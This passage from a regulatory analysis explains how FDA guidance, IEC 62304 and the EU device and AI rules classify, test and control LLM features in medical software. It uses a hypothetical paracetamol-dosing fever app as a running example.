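| Switching to another supplier's LLM | Perhaps, but the plan would need to define acceptable replacements closely |
| Using whatever version the supplier currently offers | No, because users could get a version that nobody has tested in the app |
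| Letting the LLM calculate the dose | Very unlikely, because the hazard analysis relies on the formula |
| Diagnosing the cause of the fever | No, because this is a new intended use |

Some changes are too small to need a PCCP. If the developer rewords the app's greeting, it can probably just record the change in its own quality system.

A PCCP can in principle cover a model that updates itself automatically, but the FDA said in November 2024 that it had yet to authorise any device with an "unlocked" model. For LLMs, a more realistic use of a PCCP is to cover a series of tested replacements. The FDA has already cleared one app with an LLM feature, UpDoc, along with a PCCP.

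A developer who uses a competitor's device with a PCCP as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that the FDA originally authorised, not with one updated under the plan. This prevents a chain of 510(k) clearances from relying on versions that the agency has never examined.

### A draft, a withdrawal and two meetings

The FDA has not finalized its main guidance on AI devices as a group. In January 2025 it published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, marked "Not for implementation". The draft covers the whole life of an AI device, including data management, bias and transparency. Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026) still treated it as a draft in May 2026. According to Jama Software's *FDA Issues Comprehensive Draft Guidance for Developers of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for comments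 on whether its recommendations were adequate for generative AI, which suggests the agency had doubts. Developers can use the draft to anticipate a reviewer's questions, but following it does not guarantee that the FDA will authorize a device.

In January 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD). The guidance had adopted an international framework for showing that software's output has a sound link to the patient's condition, is technically accurate and achieves its purpose in real patients. Akin Gump notes that the guidance had never changed what a submission must contain, and that the FDA gave no reason for withdrawing it. Developers' legal obligations are therefore unchanged, but they have lost an official outline for organising clinical evidence. The outline suited LLMs fairly well, because none of its three criteria assumes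 that the output will be the same each time.

The FDA has also twice consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, about generative devices. The November 2024 meeting covered generative devices in general, and the November 2025 meeting covered those for mental health. The committee can't set requirements, but the FDA explained its thinking on evidence in a briefing paper for the first meeting. The agency wrote that monitoring after sale has to address some of the uncertainty that earlier testing leaves, and that it may require this monitoring for certain devices. The paper had also mentioned chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness as possible devices, so mental health was an obvious subject for the second meeting.

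It is not settled whether the FDA has enough power over devices already on sale. The Congressional Research Service says Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new authority to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. It adds that some stakeholders consider the FDA's existing powers adequate.

### Does the FDA demand deterministic software?

None of these documents requires software to be deterministic, and several passages assume that outputs can vary. The FDA describes generative output as "variable by design" and discusses how a developer might demonstrate "acceptable variability in device performance". It also asks about an LLM's temperature setting, which controls how random the output is.

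The general software guidance is also flexible. A test passes if the actual results are "acceptably equivalent" to the expected ones, not necessarily identical. The FDA comes closest to demanding determinism when it defines validation partly as showing that software can "consistently" fulfil its requirements. But the developer writes those requirements, and the software's wording can vary as long as it meets them consistently.

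A footnote in the 2024 briefing paper treats "unlocked" as interchangeable with "continual machine learning", meaning a model that keeps changing as it learns. The FDA's record on unlocked models therefore doesn't amount to a ban on models whose answers vary.

Fixed code fits the FDA's format for evidence much more easily than an LLM does. Each test of fixed code has a definite expected result, failures are repeatable, and a reviewer can trace a hazard to the line of code that controls it. An LLM's developer can fill in the same documents but must first justify the choice of test messages, the number of repetitions, the pass mark and the method of grading free text. The FDA has offered no standard answers on these choices, and in its August 2026 discussion paper it was still asking how to evaluate such devices.

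The FDA observed in the 2024 paper that controls on a generative device's inputs or outputs can allow developers to use existing quantitative test methods. Testing the fever app is easier if a formula calculates the dose, because the developer can test all 64,000 or so combinations of age and weight and attach the results. If the LLM calculates it, the developer has to persuade a reviewer that a sample of conversations was large and realistic enough to represent all the others.

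## How does IEC 62304 treat a component whose behaviour cannot be fully specified?

A developer can replace some of the FDA's paperwork with a declaration of conformity to IEC 62304, but the declaration isn't evidence of how often an LLM is right. The standard governs how a company develops and maintains its software. The current edition, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), defines compliance as carrying out a list of processes, activities and tasks. An assessor judges compliance by inspecting the documents and how the company works. Developers choose their own methods and document formats.

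IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release, even for a device that consists entirely of software. A fever app could therefore comply fully and still confuse the parents who use it. The standard does cover harm that software causes indirectly, for example by "providing misleading information that could cause inappropriate treatment", so an app that only gives information is within its scope.

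In the US, the FDA recognises the 2015 edition as a consensus standard, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. In the EU, CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015) records that the European standards body adopted the 2015 text under a mandate for the older device directives. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, wrote that this version was still not harmonised but represented the state of the art. European makers can therefore cite it as good practice, but it lacks the legal weight of a harmonised standard.

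### Safety classes A, B and C

The developer has to assign the software to one of three safety classes based on the worst harm it could contribute to, after accounting for controls *outside* the software. Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* quotes the definitions of the upper two classes, and the institute's guide to the classes describes the work each class requires.

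| Class | Harm the software could contribute to | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or the remaining risk is acceptable | Planning, requirements, system testing, release, risk management, version control, problem resolution |
| B | Injury that is not serious | All of the above, plus an architecture, checks on individual units and integration testing |
| C | Death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design |

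Software that its maker hasn't classified counts as class C. The Johner Institute thinks arguing over whether software is class B or class C is mostly a waste of time, because professional developers do the extra work anyway. It calls the standard "the lower limit of non-professionalism" and recommends working to class C throughout.

### Why a low error rate doesn't lower the class

The 2006 edition required developers to assume a 100% probability of software failure because there was no agreed way to determine the real figure with traditional statistics. Many readers applied this assumption to their whole risk analysis. As the Johner Institute points out, that would make the risk of almost any standalone medical software look unacceptable. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, explained that the assumption was meant only for choosing the safety class.

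The 2015 edition clarifies that the probability of failure "shall be assumed to be 1" when the developer determines the class, but that the developer may use realistic probabilities when estimating risk. Medical Device HQ's *Risk control measures in medical device software* notes that assuming a failure does not mean assuming harm. A parent might spot the wrong dose, or the child might tolerate it.

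An LLM that gets the dose wrong in one conversation out of ten belongs in the same safety class as one that gets it wrong in one out of ten million, provided their worst mistakes are equally dangerous. The second model poses far less risk, and the developer can say so in the risk analysis, but the class depends on what could happen once the software has failed.

A control outside the software can lower the software safety class because it still works when the software fails. Suppose the developer sold the fever app with a dosing syringe that a pharmacist had locked at the child's maximum dose. If the app recommended ten times too much, the parent couldn't draw it up. A dose limit written into the app can't lower the class, because it is part of the software that the developer must assume has failed.

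The Johner Institute's examples of outside controls include mechanical limits, a second software system that runs on its own hardware and checks the first, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. A monitoring component within the same software system can't lower the safety class, though it can reduce the risk.

A consumer app has few external controls available because it usually comes without hardware or a clinician. The institute's article on failure probability even states that external measures do not work for standalone software. That seems too strong, since its own list includes checks by users. But the user is often the only external control available, and the maker would normally need usability tests to show that users catch the errors.

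### Treating a supplier's LLM as SOUP

IEC 62304 has a category, *software of unknown provenance* (SOUP), for widely available software components that were not developed for use in a medical device, such as an operating system or an open-source library.

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) argues that a third-party machine-learning model counts as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) whether the developer installs it as a library, calls it as an online service or loads it as data. IEC 62304's design and implementation requirements do not apply to SOUP. A class C device can therefore include a component whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. The developer doesn't have to write a detailed design for that component but does have to manage it from the outside.

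People in the industry don't all think of LLMs as SOUP. In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues report a quick quiz of 44 people at a device cybersecurity conference in October 2025. Only 34% classed a pre-trained model as SOUP, while 43% called it an "AI component". The quiz was small, and a model can be both. The researchers consider such models "a special kind of SOUP" and object that current standards require no more control over them than over any other bought-in component.

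IEC 62304 requires the developer to state what the component has to do and how well. According to MedDeviceGuide, a guide site for device makers, this means its job within the particular device, not its general abilities. A developer can meet this requirement for an LLM if the job is narrow. In the fever app, the LLM could be required to return the child's weight and unit as the parent wrote them, or report that the message contains no weight. It would have to do this correctly in at least 99% of test messages and within five seconds. "Give safe advice about fever" isn't a usable requirement until somebody defines safe advice.

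The developer must also specify the hardware the component needs. For a hosted model, this is close to a formality because the hardware belongs to the supplier.

Every SOUP item needs a unique identity. OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic let customers request a model by name and release date, and no longer modify the weights of such a version. The name and date are therefore enough to fill in the register.

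But the name identifies only the model, and the answers also depend on the supplier's servers and the software running on them. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) measures how the output of commercial LLM services varies across repeated requests, routes and days. It notes that in a deterministic pipeline "any later difference can be attributed to a change". A developer who gets a different answer from a hosted LLM can't conclude that something changed, because the difference might be due to chance.

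A developer who runs an open model can do better by recording the exact model files and the software that runs them. Special code can also keep the answers from depending on how the server groups requests. Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* advises developers to prefer models whose weights they can freeze, and suggests that open models may suit this better than some hosted services.

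The developer has to review the supplier's published list of *anomalies*, or defects, and decide whether any could make the device unsafe. This works well for a database library. If its maintainers announce that version 4.2 rounds certain numbers wrongly, the developer can check whether the app uses the affected function.

For an LLM, the duty to review published anomalies is largely nominal. IEC defines an anomaly as a departure from what someone expects, based on specifications and similar documents or on "someone's perceptions or experiences". No supplier promises in a specification that a general-purpose model will read children's weights correctly, so a misread weight doesn't breach one. Under the second half of the definition, every answer that disappoints someone is an anomaly, and no supplier could list them all. Suppliers mostly publish test scores, general limitations and service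 outages. The developer can file these and truthfully write "no relevant anomalies published", but this gives an assessor almost no information.

The developer's own list of known defects, which the FDA expects anyway, would be more useful. St John Lynch and colleagues also recommend reviewing any results the supplier has published from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They advise the developer to test for the worst case if the supplier discloses too little.

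The developer has to consider how a failure of the software of unknown provenance (SOUP) could lead to harm. This is feasible for an LLM with a narrow job, such as returning a weight, because the developer can list the possible failures (a wrong weight, a wrong unit, an invented weight, no reply) without knowing what causes them. For a free-form chatbot, there is no clear point at which such a list is complete.

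The developer may also need to segregate the SOUP from critical code, so that a fault in one can't interfere with the other. A hosted LLM makes this easy because it runs on someone else's computers and can't access the app's code.

**Change control.** The developer needs a process for evaluating upgrades and must analyse how each one affects safety and the existing risk controls. For an ordinary library, the release notes show which functions have changed, so the developer can concentrate on those. A note that a new LLM is "better at reasoning" doesn't help the developer predict how it will handle a phrase like "two and a bit". The developer can still comply, but only by repeating the whole set of tests to measure the upgrade's effects.

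A supplier can also change or retire a hosted model. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (Granlund, Mikkonen and Stirbu, 2021) described this lack of control for cloud services before LLMs became common.

Auditors disagree about whether this rules out hosted models. In November 2025, after an informal conversation with someone at a notified body, OpenRegulatory told developers that they couldn't use hosted models for now. By March 2026 its founder, Oliver Eidel, had heard from other auditors, some of whom regarded a hosted LLM as "just like any other library", while others rejected it because the device maker lacked full control over its development. These reports are anonymous and second-hand. The second group's objection would also exclude most SOUP, since device makers rarely control the development of software they didn't write. The risk of losing access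 to the model is a better objection, but Eidel argues that a small company hosting its own LLM may end up with a weaker model on less reliable servers.

### The fever app's safety class

In the first version of the fever app, the LLM gives the parent a dose of paracetamol. The developer has to assume that the software fails, and the worst plausible failure is a large overdose. Nothing outside the software reliably prevents that harm, because the parent opened the app to find out the dose and may have no idea what it should be, so the app belongs in class C.

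The developer then has to write a detailed design for the app's own code, including the login screen and the chat window, but not for the LLM that determines the child's dose of medicine, because the LLM is SOUP (software of unknown provenance).

In the second version, the LLM fills in fields for the child's age and weight, the parent confirms them, and fixed code computes the dose. The app is still in class C because a bug in the formula could cause the same overdose, but the developer can now specify, design in detail and test the most dangerous step.

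The developer could even prove that the formula's code is correct. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, describe how formal verification shows mathematically that code meets its specification in every execution the specification allows. If the proof fails, the method returns the inputs that break the code. Several of them work for companies with an interest in verification. Their paper is about artificial organs, and a dose formula is a far simpler target. The LLM's reading of a message cannot be verified this way, because nobody can write a complete specification of what parents might mean.

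Components can have different classes if the developer shows that they are sufficiently independent, so the LLM could have a lower class than the rest of the app. The highest component class still determines the class of the whole system. The parent's confirmation might count as a control outside the software because a user performs it. If usability tests showed that parents almost always caught a wrong weight, the developer would have an argument for putting the LLM in class B or even A. That argument would be risky, since a tired parent may tap "yes" without reading or may not know the child's weight in kilograms.

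Segregation alone wouldn't justify the lower class. It prevents the LLM from crashing the formula or altering its code, but the LLM can cause harm without doing either. If the LLM again mistakes an age of 27 months for a weight of 27 kilograms and the parent confirms it, the wrong weight reaches the formula through the channel the developer built for weights. The formula then calculates correctly from that weight and gives 405 milligrams instead of 180. A rule that rejects implausible weights for the child's age would catch this mistake, but it wouldn't lower the class either if it ran in the same software system.

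The developer might instead send each message to a second LLM, run by another supplier, and ask the parent to type in the weight if the two disagree. This resembles the independent checking system that can lower a software safety class. But two models could easily misread the same ambiguous message in the same way, so separate hardware wouldn't be enough to show that they fail independently.

### The second edition and the new AI standards

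Developers still have to work with IEC 62304 as published in 2006 and amended in 2015, before today's LLMs existed. The committee withdrew a draft of a second edition around the end of 2021 and started again. Its next draft, in 2025, received just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. The committee's business plan, IEC (2026), gives 2028 as the publication date.

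The drafts would replace the three classes with two levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Both versions of the fever app would be in level II. According to slides from Qualio, which sells quality-management software, developers would have to plan the architecture at both levels, and the committee's design specification suggests annexes on AI and cloud computing. None of these reported changes concerns the assumption that software fails or the duties for SOUP.

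The second edition's wider scope may matter more to consumer apps. It is to cover *health software*, which includes programs for maintaining or improving a person's health, whether or not they are devices. An LLM sleep coach that the FDA leaves unregulated would be within that scope. Its maker wouldn't have to follow the standard, but customers and courts could judge the maker's work against it.

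Standards written specifically for medical AI are closer to publication. IEC planned to publish the first of them in 2026. One project, IEC 63450, covers the testing of AI-enabled devices and had reached the committee draft for vote stage by the summer. DIN, the German standards body, opened the text to public comment from 24 July to 24 September (*Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Another IEC project team is working on an evaluation process for such devices, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device*.

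These projects may still not help a developer decide whether a supplier's model is suitable. St John Lynch and colleagues, two of whom sit on the relevant committees, found no project on pre-trained models for healthcare at either IEC or the European standards bodies. China has had a standard for such models since 2024. The researchers have written a checklist for evaluating the models and want IEC to publish it as a technical report, which would be guidance rather than a requirement.

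### Do statistical pass marks already fit the standard?

Eidel argues in his OpenRegulatory article that LLMs need no special treatment because they are simply machine learning, which device makers have used for years. He worked on software that screens mammograms for breast cancer, and his team got it certified in the EU by freezing the model and documenting its training data, test set and results. On this view, developers of LLM features should do the same.

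The text of IEC 62304 partly supports him. It lets the developer choose the methods and write the requirements, and a requirement can be a success rate. Requirements for identical outputs are rare in neighbouring fields too. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* identifies only one text that requires them, a draft annex to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines, and its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models.

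A statistical pass mark is also easy to set. The Johner Institute suggests makers can assume a failure rate of no more than 1% per use for new software they have developed properly and tested almost completely. The fever app's developer could hold the LLM to the same figure. If the model misread the weight in at most four of 1,000 randomly chosen messages, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many of those errors the parent or the app's other checks would catch.

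One objection is that the result applies only to messages like the ones in the sample. Parents' messages vary more widely than mammograms, which come from a limited range of machines and show the same part of the body. A sample written by the developer may contain few of the misspelt messages that people send in the middle of the night.

The Johner Institute's figure also relies partly on *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Coverage is informative for conventional software because an untested line may contain a bug. A single message could run most of the code that operates an LLM but reveal very little about the model's behaviour, which comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from lines a programmer wrote.

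If the LLM passes with three errors in 1,000, those three misread weights are still anomalies because they are not what anyone expected. The standard requires the developer to investigate reported problems and analyse them for trends. Trend analysis suits an LLM well, but investigation often doesn't because there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

Eidel's view holds up fairly well for the second version of the fever app, where each extracted weight is either right or wrong and the developer can count the errors. It is much weaker for an LLM that writes advice, because someone has to decide which answers count as errors before setting a pass mark, and IEC 62304 leaves that decision to the developer.

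## How do the EU's device and AI rules classify and test an LLM feature?

IEC 62304 lets the developer decide which of an LLM's answers count as errors. In the EU, most developers of medical software must then convince a notified body that they decided well. This requirement depends on the product's risk class under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The MDR classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III, and they are separate from the IEC 62304 safety classes. Developers certify class I software themselves, but a notified body must assess software in class IIa or higher before it is sold.

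### Is the feature a device?

The Medical Device Coordination Group's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, sets out steps for deciding whether software has a medical purpose and is therefore a device. The group revised it in June 2025. Sideri (2025), in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, notes that the core principles stayed the same but the text now expressly covers software that uses AI.

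The developer of an LLM feature first has to ask whether the software does more than store, transmit or look up information. The Medical Device Coordination Group leaves "simple search" outside the rules, but it doesn't count a natural-language search as simple if the search contributes to a medical purpose, so a developer can't keep an LLM unregulated just by calling it a search tool. The developer also has to ask whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients. Software that only provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways doesn't meet this test. A fever library that shows every parent the same articles is therefore not a device, but it becomes one if the maker adds an LLM to answer questions about a particular child's treatment.

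Some features that are unregulated in the US are devices in the EU. The EU group counts medical software as a device whether professionals or laypeople use it, so the nurses' version of the fever app would need a CE mark, though it might go unregulated in the US. A symptom checklist that suggests possible illnesses would also need one, although the FDA chooses not to regulate such checklists.

### Rule 11 and the nearly empty class I

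Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of most medical software. Software falls in class IIa if it provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. (Software that only controls a physical device takes that device's class instead, as the Johner Institute explains.)

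Very little medical software falls into class I, because the Medical Device Coordination Group thinks the opening words of Rule 11 describe how practically all medical software works. Its examples of class I software are narrow, such as an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. Software for contraception is in class IIb under a separate rule, even if it uses much the same calculation as the conception app. The consultancy OpenRegulatory wrote in a newsletter that the class I situation had been "a mess" between 2020 and 2022 and still was after the 2025 revision.

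The group offers a table to help makers apply the rule, adapted from an international framework:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The table intentionally omits class I, but it shows that software for a minor complaint still needs a notified body if its information is used in diagnosis or treatment.

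Suppose a chatbot suggests what might be causing a user's symptoms and how soon to see a doctor. It would be in class IIa if it dealt only with colds and hay fever. But people also ask chatbots about chest pain, and when several parts of the rules apply to a product, the strictest one determines its class. A chatbot intended to diagnose heart attacks would be in class III. If it only directed people with chest pain to the right kind of care, the maker could argue for class IIb. The maker could lower the class by restricting the intended purpose, for example to skin rashes, but would then need to stop the chatbot from discussing chest pain.

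**The fever app.** Choosing a dose of paracetamol is a therapeutic decision, so the dosing feature is at least class IIa. The table also suggests class IIa, since most fevers in children aren't serious. The wording of Rule 11 suggests a higher class, because a large overdose can kill the child. The results differ because the table is based on how ill the child is, while the rule is based on the harm the decision could cause. The group describes the table as illustrative, so a developer who relied on it to claim class IIa would be taking a risk. A feature that tracked the child's temperature might also count as monitoring. The group considers body temperature a vital sign, but it puts software for routine home readings in class IIa.

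The app's class depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how it works (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2019-11*, 2026), so replacing the LLM with a formula wouldn't change the class.

These rules don't protect users if an app's maker ignores them. Stephen Gilbert, the professor who argued that LLM chatbots need approval as devices, told TU Dresden (2024) that safe development required authorities to enforce existing law in clear cases where unsafe LLM apps were already on the market.

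### Does repeatability mean identical answers?

Annex I of the MDR contains the safety and performance requirements for devices of every class. Section 17.1 requires makers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". Almost the same words appeared in the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, before LLMs existed.

Reliability and performance are fairly easy to apply to an LLM feature, which has to keep working under the expected conditions and do what its maker claims. Repeatability is harder to apply. On a strict reading, the same message must always produce the same text. This reading is practical because an assessor can test it easily and a developer can investigate a complaint by entering the user's message again. An LLM that picks its words at random would fail, and a hosted one might fail even with its temperature set to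 zero.

The better reading is that the software must perform its medical task consistently. The MDR doesn't define repeatability, but in measurement science it means how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions. A home blood pressure monitor is a medical device even though it rarely shows the same figures twice in a row. The requirement also refers to the intended use, and new wording in the fever app doesn't affect that use as long as the dose stays the same.

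The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act somewhat supports this reading. MDCG (2025), a Q&A on how the AI Act and the device rules fit together, says makers must test high-risk AI against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It would be strange for the EU to require probabilistic thresholds for medical AI while prohibiting any variation in its output. But the AI Act is a separate law and doesn't define the MDR's terms, so this argument isn't conclusive.

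Even on the looser reading, an average success rate does not demonstrate repeatability. Suppose a developer sends the fever app's LLM 1,000 messages, ten times each, and it misreads the weight in 100 of the 10,000 runs. If the errors fall at random, about 96 of the messages will produce a wrong weight at least once. If they are systematic, only ten messages will fail, but they will fail every time. The error rate is 1% in both cases, but the model is repeatable only in the second. The developer needs to report how often repeated answers agree as well as how often they are right.

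Annex I also has a section on devices for laypeople, which requires a device to perform properly despite the variation that the maker can reasonably expect in how laypeople use it. For an LLM feature, this may matter more than section 17.1. An app for parents could pass a strict repeatability test by always giving the same answer to "27 months" and still misread "two and a bit".

### What notified bodies have certified

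The products that notified bodies certify are a clearer guide to their views than their staff's private comments. The anonymous auditors whose opinions OpenRegulatory collected disagreed about whether a device could use a hosted LLM at all, but at least one notified body has certified a product built on an LLM.

That product is Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for medical professionals. VDE (2025), a German technology association whose experts worked with the company, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified the chatbot in class IIb. Hardian Health, a consultancy, considers it the first LLM in the world to be cleared as a medical device (*World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*). It is certified for clinical decision support, including recommendations on diagnosis.

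According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, Prof. Valmed uses an LLM to search a database of validated medical sources and includes references in its answers. The main constraints are therefore on which sources it uses and who uses it, whereas in the second version of the fever app, fixed code computes the answer. A database of good sources makes an LLM less likely to invent information, but it can still misread a source or apply it to the wrong patient. The references help a doctor catch such mistakes, but they would be much less useful to a parent who has never read a clinical guideline.

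Since Annex I's requirements apply to every device, the certificate means that a notified body accepted an LLM product as repeatable enough for its intended use. It doesn't show how the assessors interpreted "repeatable", what tests they saw or what error rate they accepted. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so later developers can't learn much from a class IIb certificate. In the US, the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears.

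A comparable certificate for an LLM that talks to patients is harder to find. The closest case is from Infermedica, which makes symptom-assessment software. Its *Not all AI is created equal* announces that the company's Triage, Intake and Follow-up modules have class IIb certification and says that patients can rely on them. This confirms that a notified body will certify AI for triage, which many people use general chatbots for. The certification does not amount to approval of a free-form LLM, because triage software can work without one.

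### Safe design before warnings

The EU ranks risk controls in the same order as the FDA, but in the EU the ranking is part of the law. Annex I requires makers to start with safe design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and, where appropriate, user training.

In the fever app, safe design would include asking which strength of syrup the parent has and showing the dose in millilitres. The developer can't replace these features with a message telling the parent to check the dose with a pharmacist.

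Chatbots that rely on disclaimers do poorly under this ranking, because a line advising users to consult a doctor comes last and does not make a wrong answer less likely. The maker of a symptom chatbot might instead restrict it to certain conditions, then add fixed code that recognises chest pain and shows the emergency number. A prompt instruction telling the LLM to be careful is harder to place in the ranking. It is part of the design, but the developer has to show how often the model follows it.

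Asking a person to check the output also belongs in the ranking, because MDCG treats human oversight as a risk control that can be part of the design. A trained professional checks Prof. Valmed's output, but in a consumer app the checker is usually the person who needed help.

### Clinical evidence

To certify software in any class, its maker must carry out a *clinical evaluation*, an assessment of the evidence that the device is safe and achieves its purpose in the people it is for. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a maker that has no clinical evidence for a medical claim may not make that claim or put the CE mark on the software as a medical device.

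MDCG points makers to separate clinical evaluation guidance, which still uses the three-part international framework that the FDA withdrew in January 2026. For the fever app, the developer would first show that dosing by weight is an accepted way to treat a child's fever, which existing medical literature could establish. The second part, technical performance, covers measures such as how often the LLM extracts the right weight. The third part, clinical performance, covers what happens when real parents use the app, including whether they pour the right amount of syrup.

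The last part is the hardest for a symptom chatbot. Its maker can compare the chatbot's advice with a panel of doctors', but that doesn't test how people describe their symptoms or what they do with the answer. If existing data don't cover this, the maker may need a *clinical investigation*, a study of the device in people. The data have to represent the intended users, and MDCG lists age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition among the characteristics that may matter. For an LLM, the maker should presumably add language and writing ability.

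For products in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies may review the technical documents for a representative sample of each maker's range instead of every product. MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules will apply to high-risk AI. A start-up with a single app can't benefit from sampling because that app would have to be reviewed anyway.

### When the model changes

A certificate covers the device that the notified body assessed. If the body examined the device individually, it must approve any later change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other devices, the maker must tell the body about planned substantial changes, and the body decides whether further assessment is needed. A maker would struggle to argue that replacing the LLM in a symptom chatbot is a minor change.

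The EU has been slower than the FDA to develop a system for approving such changes in advance. The AI Act lets a maker describe future changes in its technical documents and have the notified body check them during the original assessment. MDCG concludes that these changes will count neither as substantial modifications under the AI Act nor as changes to the certified device under the MDR. But it discusses this option for systems that "continue to learn" after sale, which an LLM with frozen weights doesn't do, even if the developer plans to replace it with a newer model next year. The AI Act's definition is more helpful because it limits substantial modifications to changes that weren't foreseen in the original assessment. In June 2025 MDCG expected international guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to be the basis for future EU guidance.

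After sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on how the device performs. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This last duty suits an LLM feature because the maker should already expect a certain rate of errors, and an unexplained increase might be the first sign that a supplier has changed something.

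The developer can detect such an increase only by counting the errors, but few parents will report a wrong dose that did no harm. The second version of the fever app provides a better measure because parents confirm the weight before the formula runs. If they usually correct the LLM in one conversation out of 100 and that rises to three, the developer should investigate before anyone is hurt.

### What the AI Act adds

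The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. MDCG explains that a medical AI system is *high-risk* if it is a device (or a safety component of one) that the MDR requires a notified body to assess. Because Rule 11 puts most medical software in class IIa or above, most medical AI will be high-risk. Being high-risk under the AI Act doesn't raise a product's MDR class.

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble those in device law, including risk management, quality management and monitoring. The maker can keep a single set of technical documents, and the notified body checks them against both laws in the same procedure. A few of the Act's duties would significantly affect an LLM feature.

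The AI Act requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In the Act, "validation data" are used to tune a model, while "testing data" are used for the independent check before sale, which is closer to what device makers call validation. A developer who uses a supplier's foundation model can control only the test data and any training it does itself. The Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on them, so a small app company in the EU doesn't have to rely on bargaining power alone to get it.

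A high-risk system must be able to automatically log events throughout its life. These logs are especially useful for an LLM because the developer may not be able to reproduce its mistakes.

**Oversight.** MDCG says the maker should design the system with "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A weight limit in separate code fits that description, but a limit only in the LLM's prompt probably doesn't, since the model may not follow it.

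The Act's oversight relies on *deployers*, the professionals or organisations that run an AI system, to monitor it and report problems to its maker. Someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. A hospital that uses Prof. Valmed would have these duties, but a parent who uses the fever app would not, so the app's developer can't count on anyone else to monitor it.

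Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This applies to chatbots in every device class and to wellness coaches that aren't devices.

### The delay to August 2028

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the AI Act's other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026.

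The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month.

The trade association MedTech Europe wanted more than a delay. It had asked for the AI requirements to reach device makers only through the MDR and its counterpart for laboratory tests (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Industrial AI won an exemption in the negotiations, but medical devices didn't. Device makers did get a provision against duplication, which allows the EU to limit specific AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall (artificialintelligenceact.eu).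 The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, which would leave makers a year to prepare.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not immediately apply to some products already on the market. Before the postponement, MDCG wrote that the duties would apply to an existing device only after a significant change in its design. If that still holds with the new date, a developer who replaces the LLM in an older product after August 2028 may bring the whole product under the Act.

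### The proposal to revise the MDR

The MDR may change before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision. It would relax the classification rules for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

The proposal was still going through the legislature in December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's public health committee kept most of it and made some changes. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their position in the Council on 8 December. The Parliament and Council still have to agree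 on a text, and the present Rule 11 remains in force until a new one replaces it.

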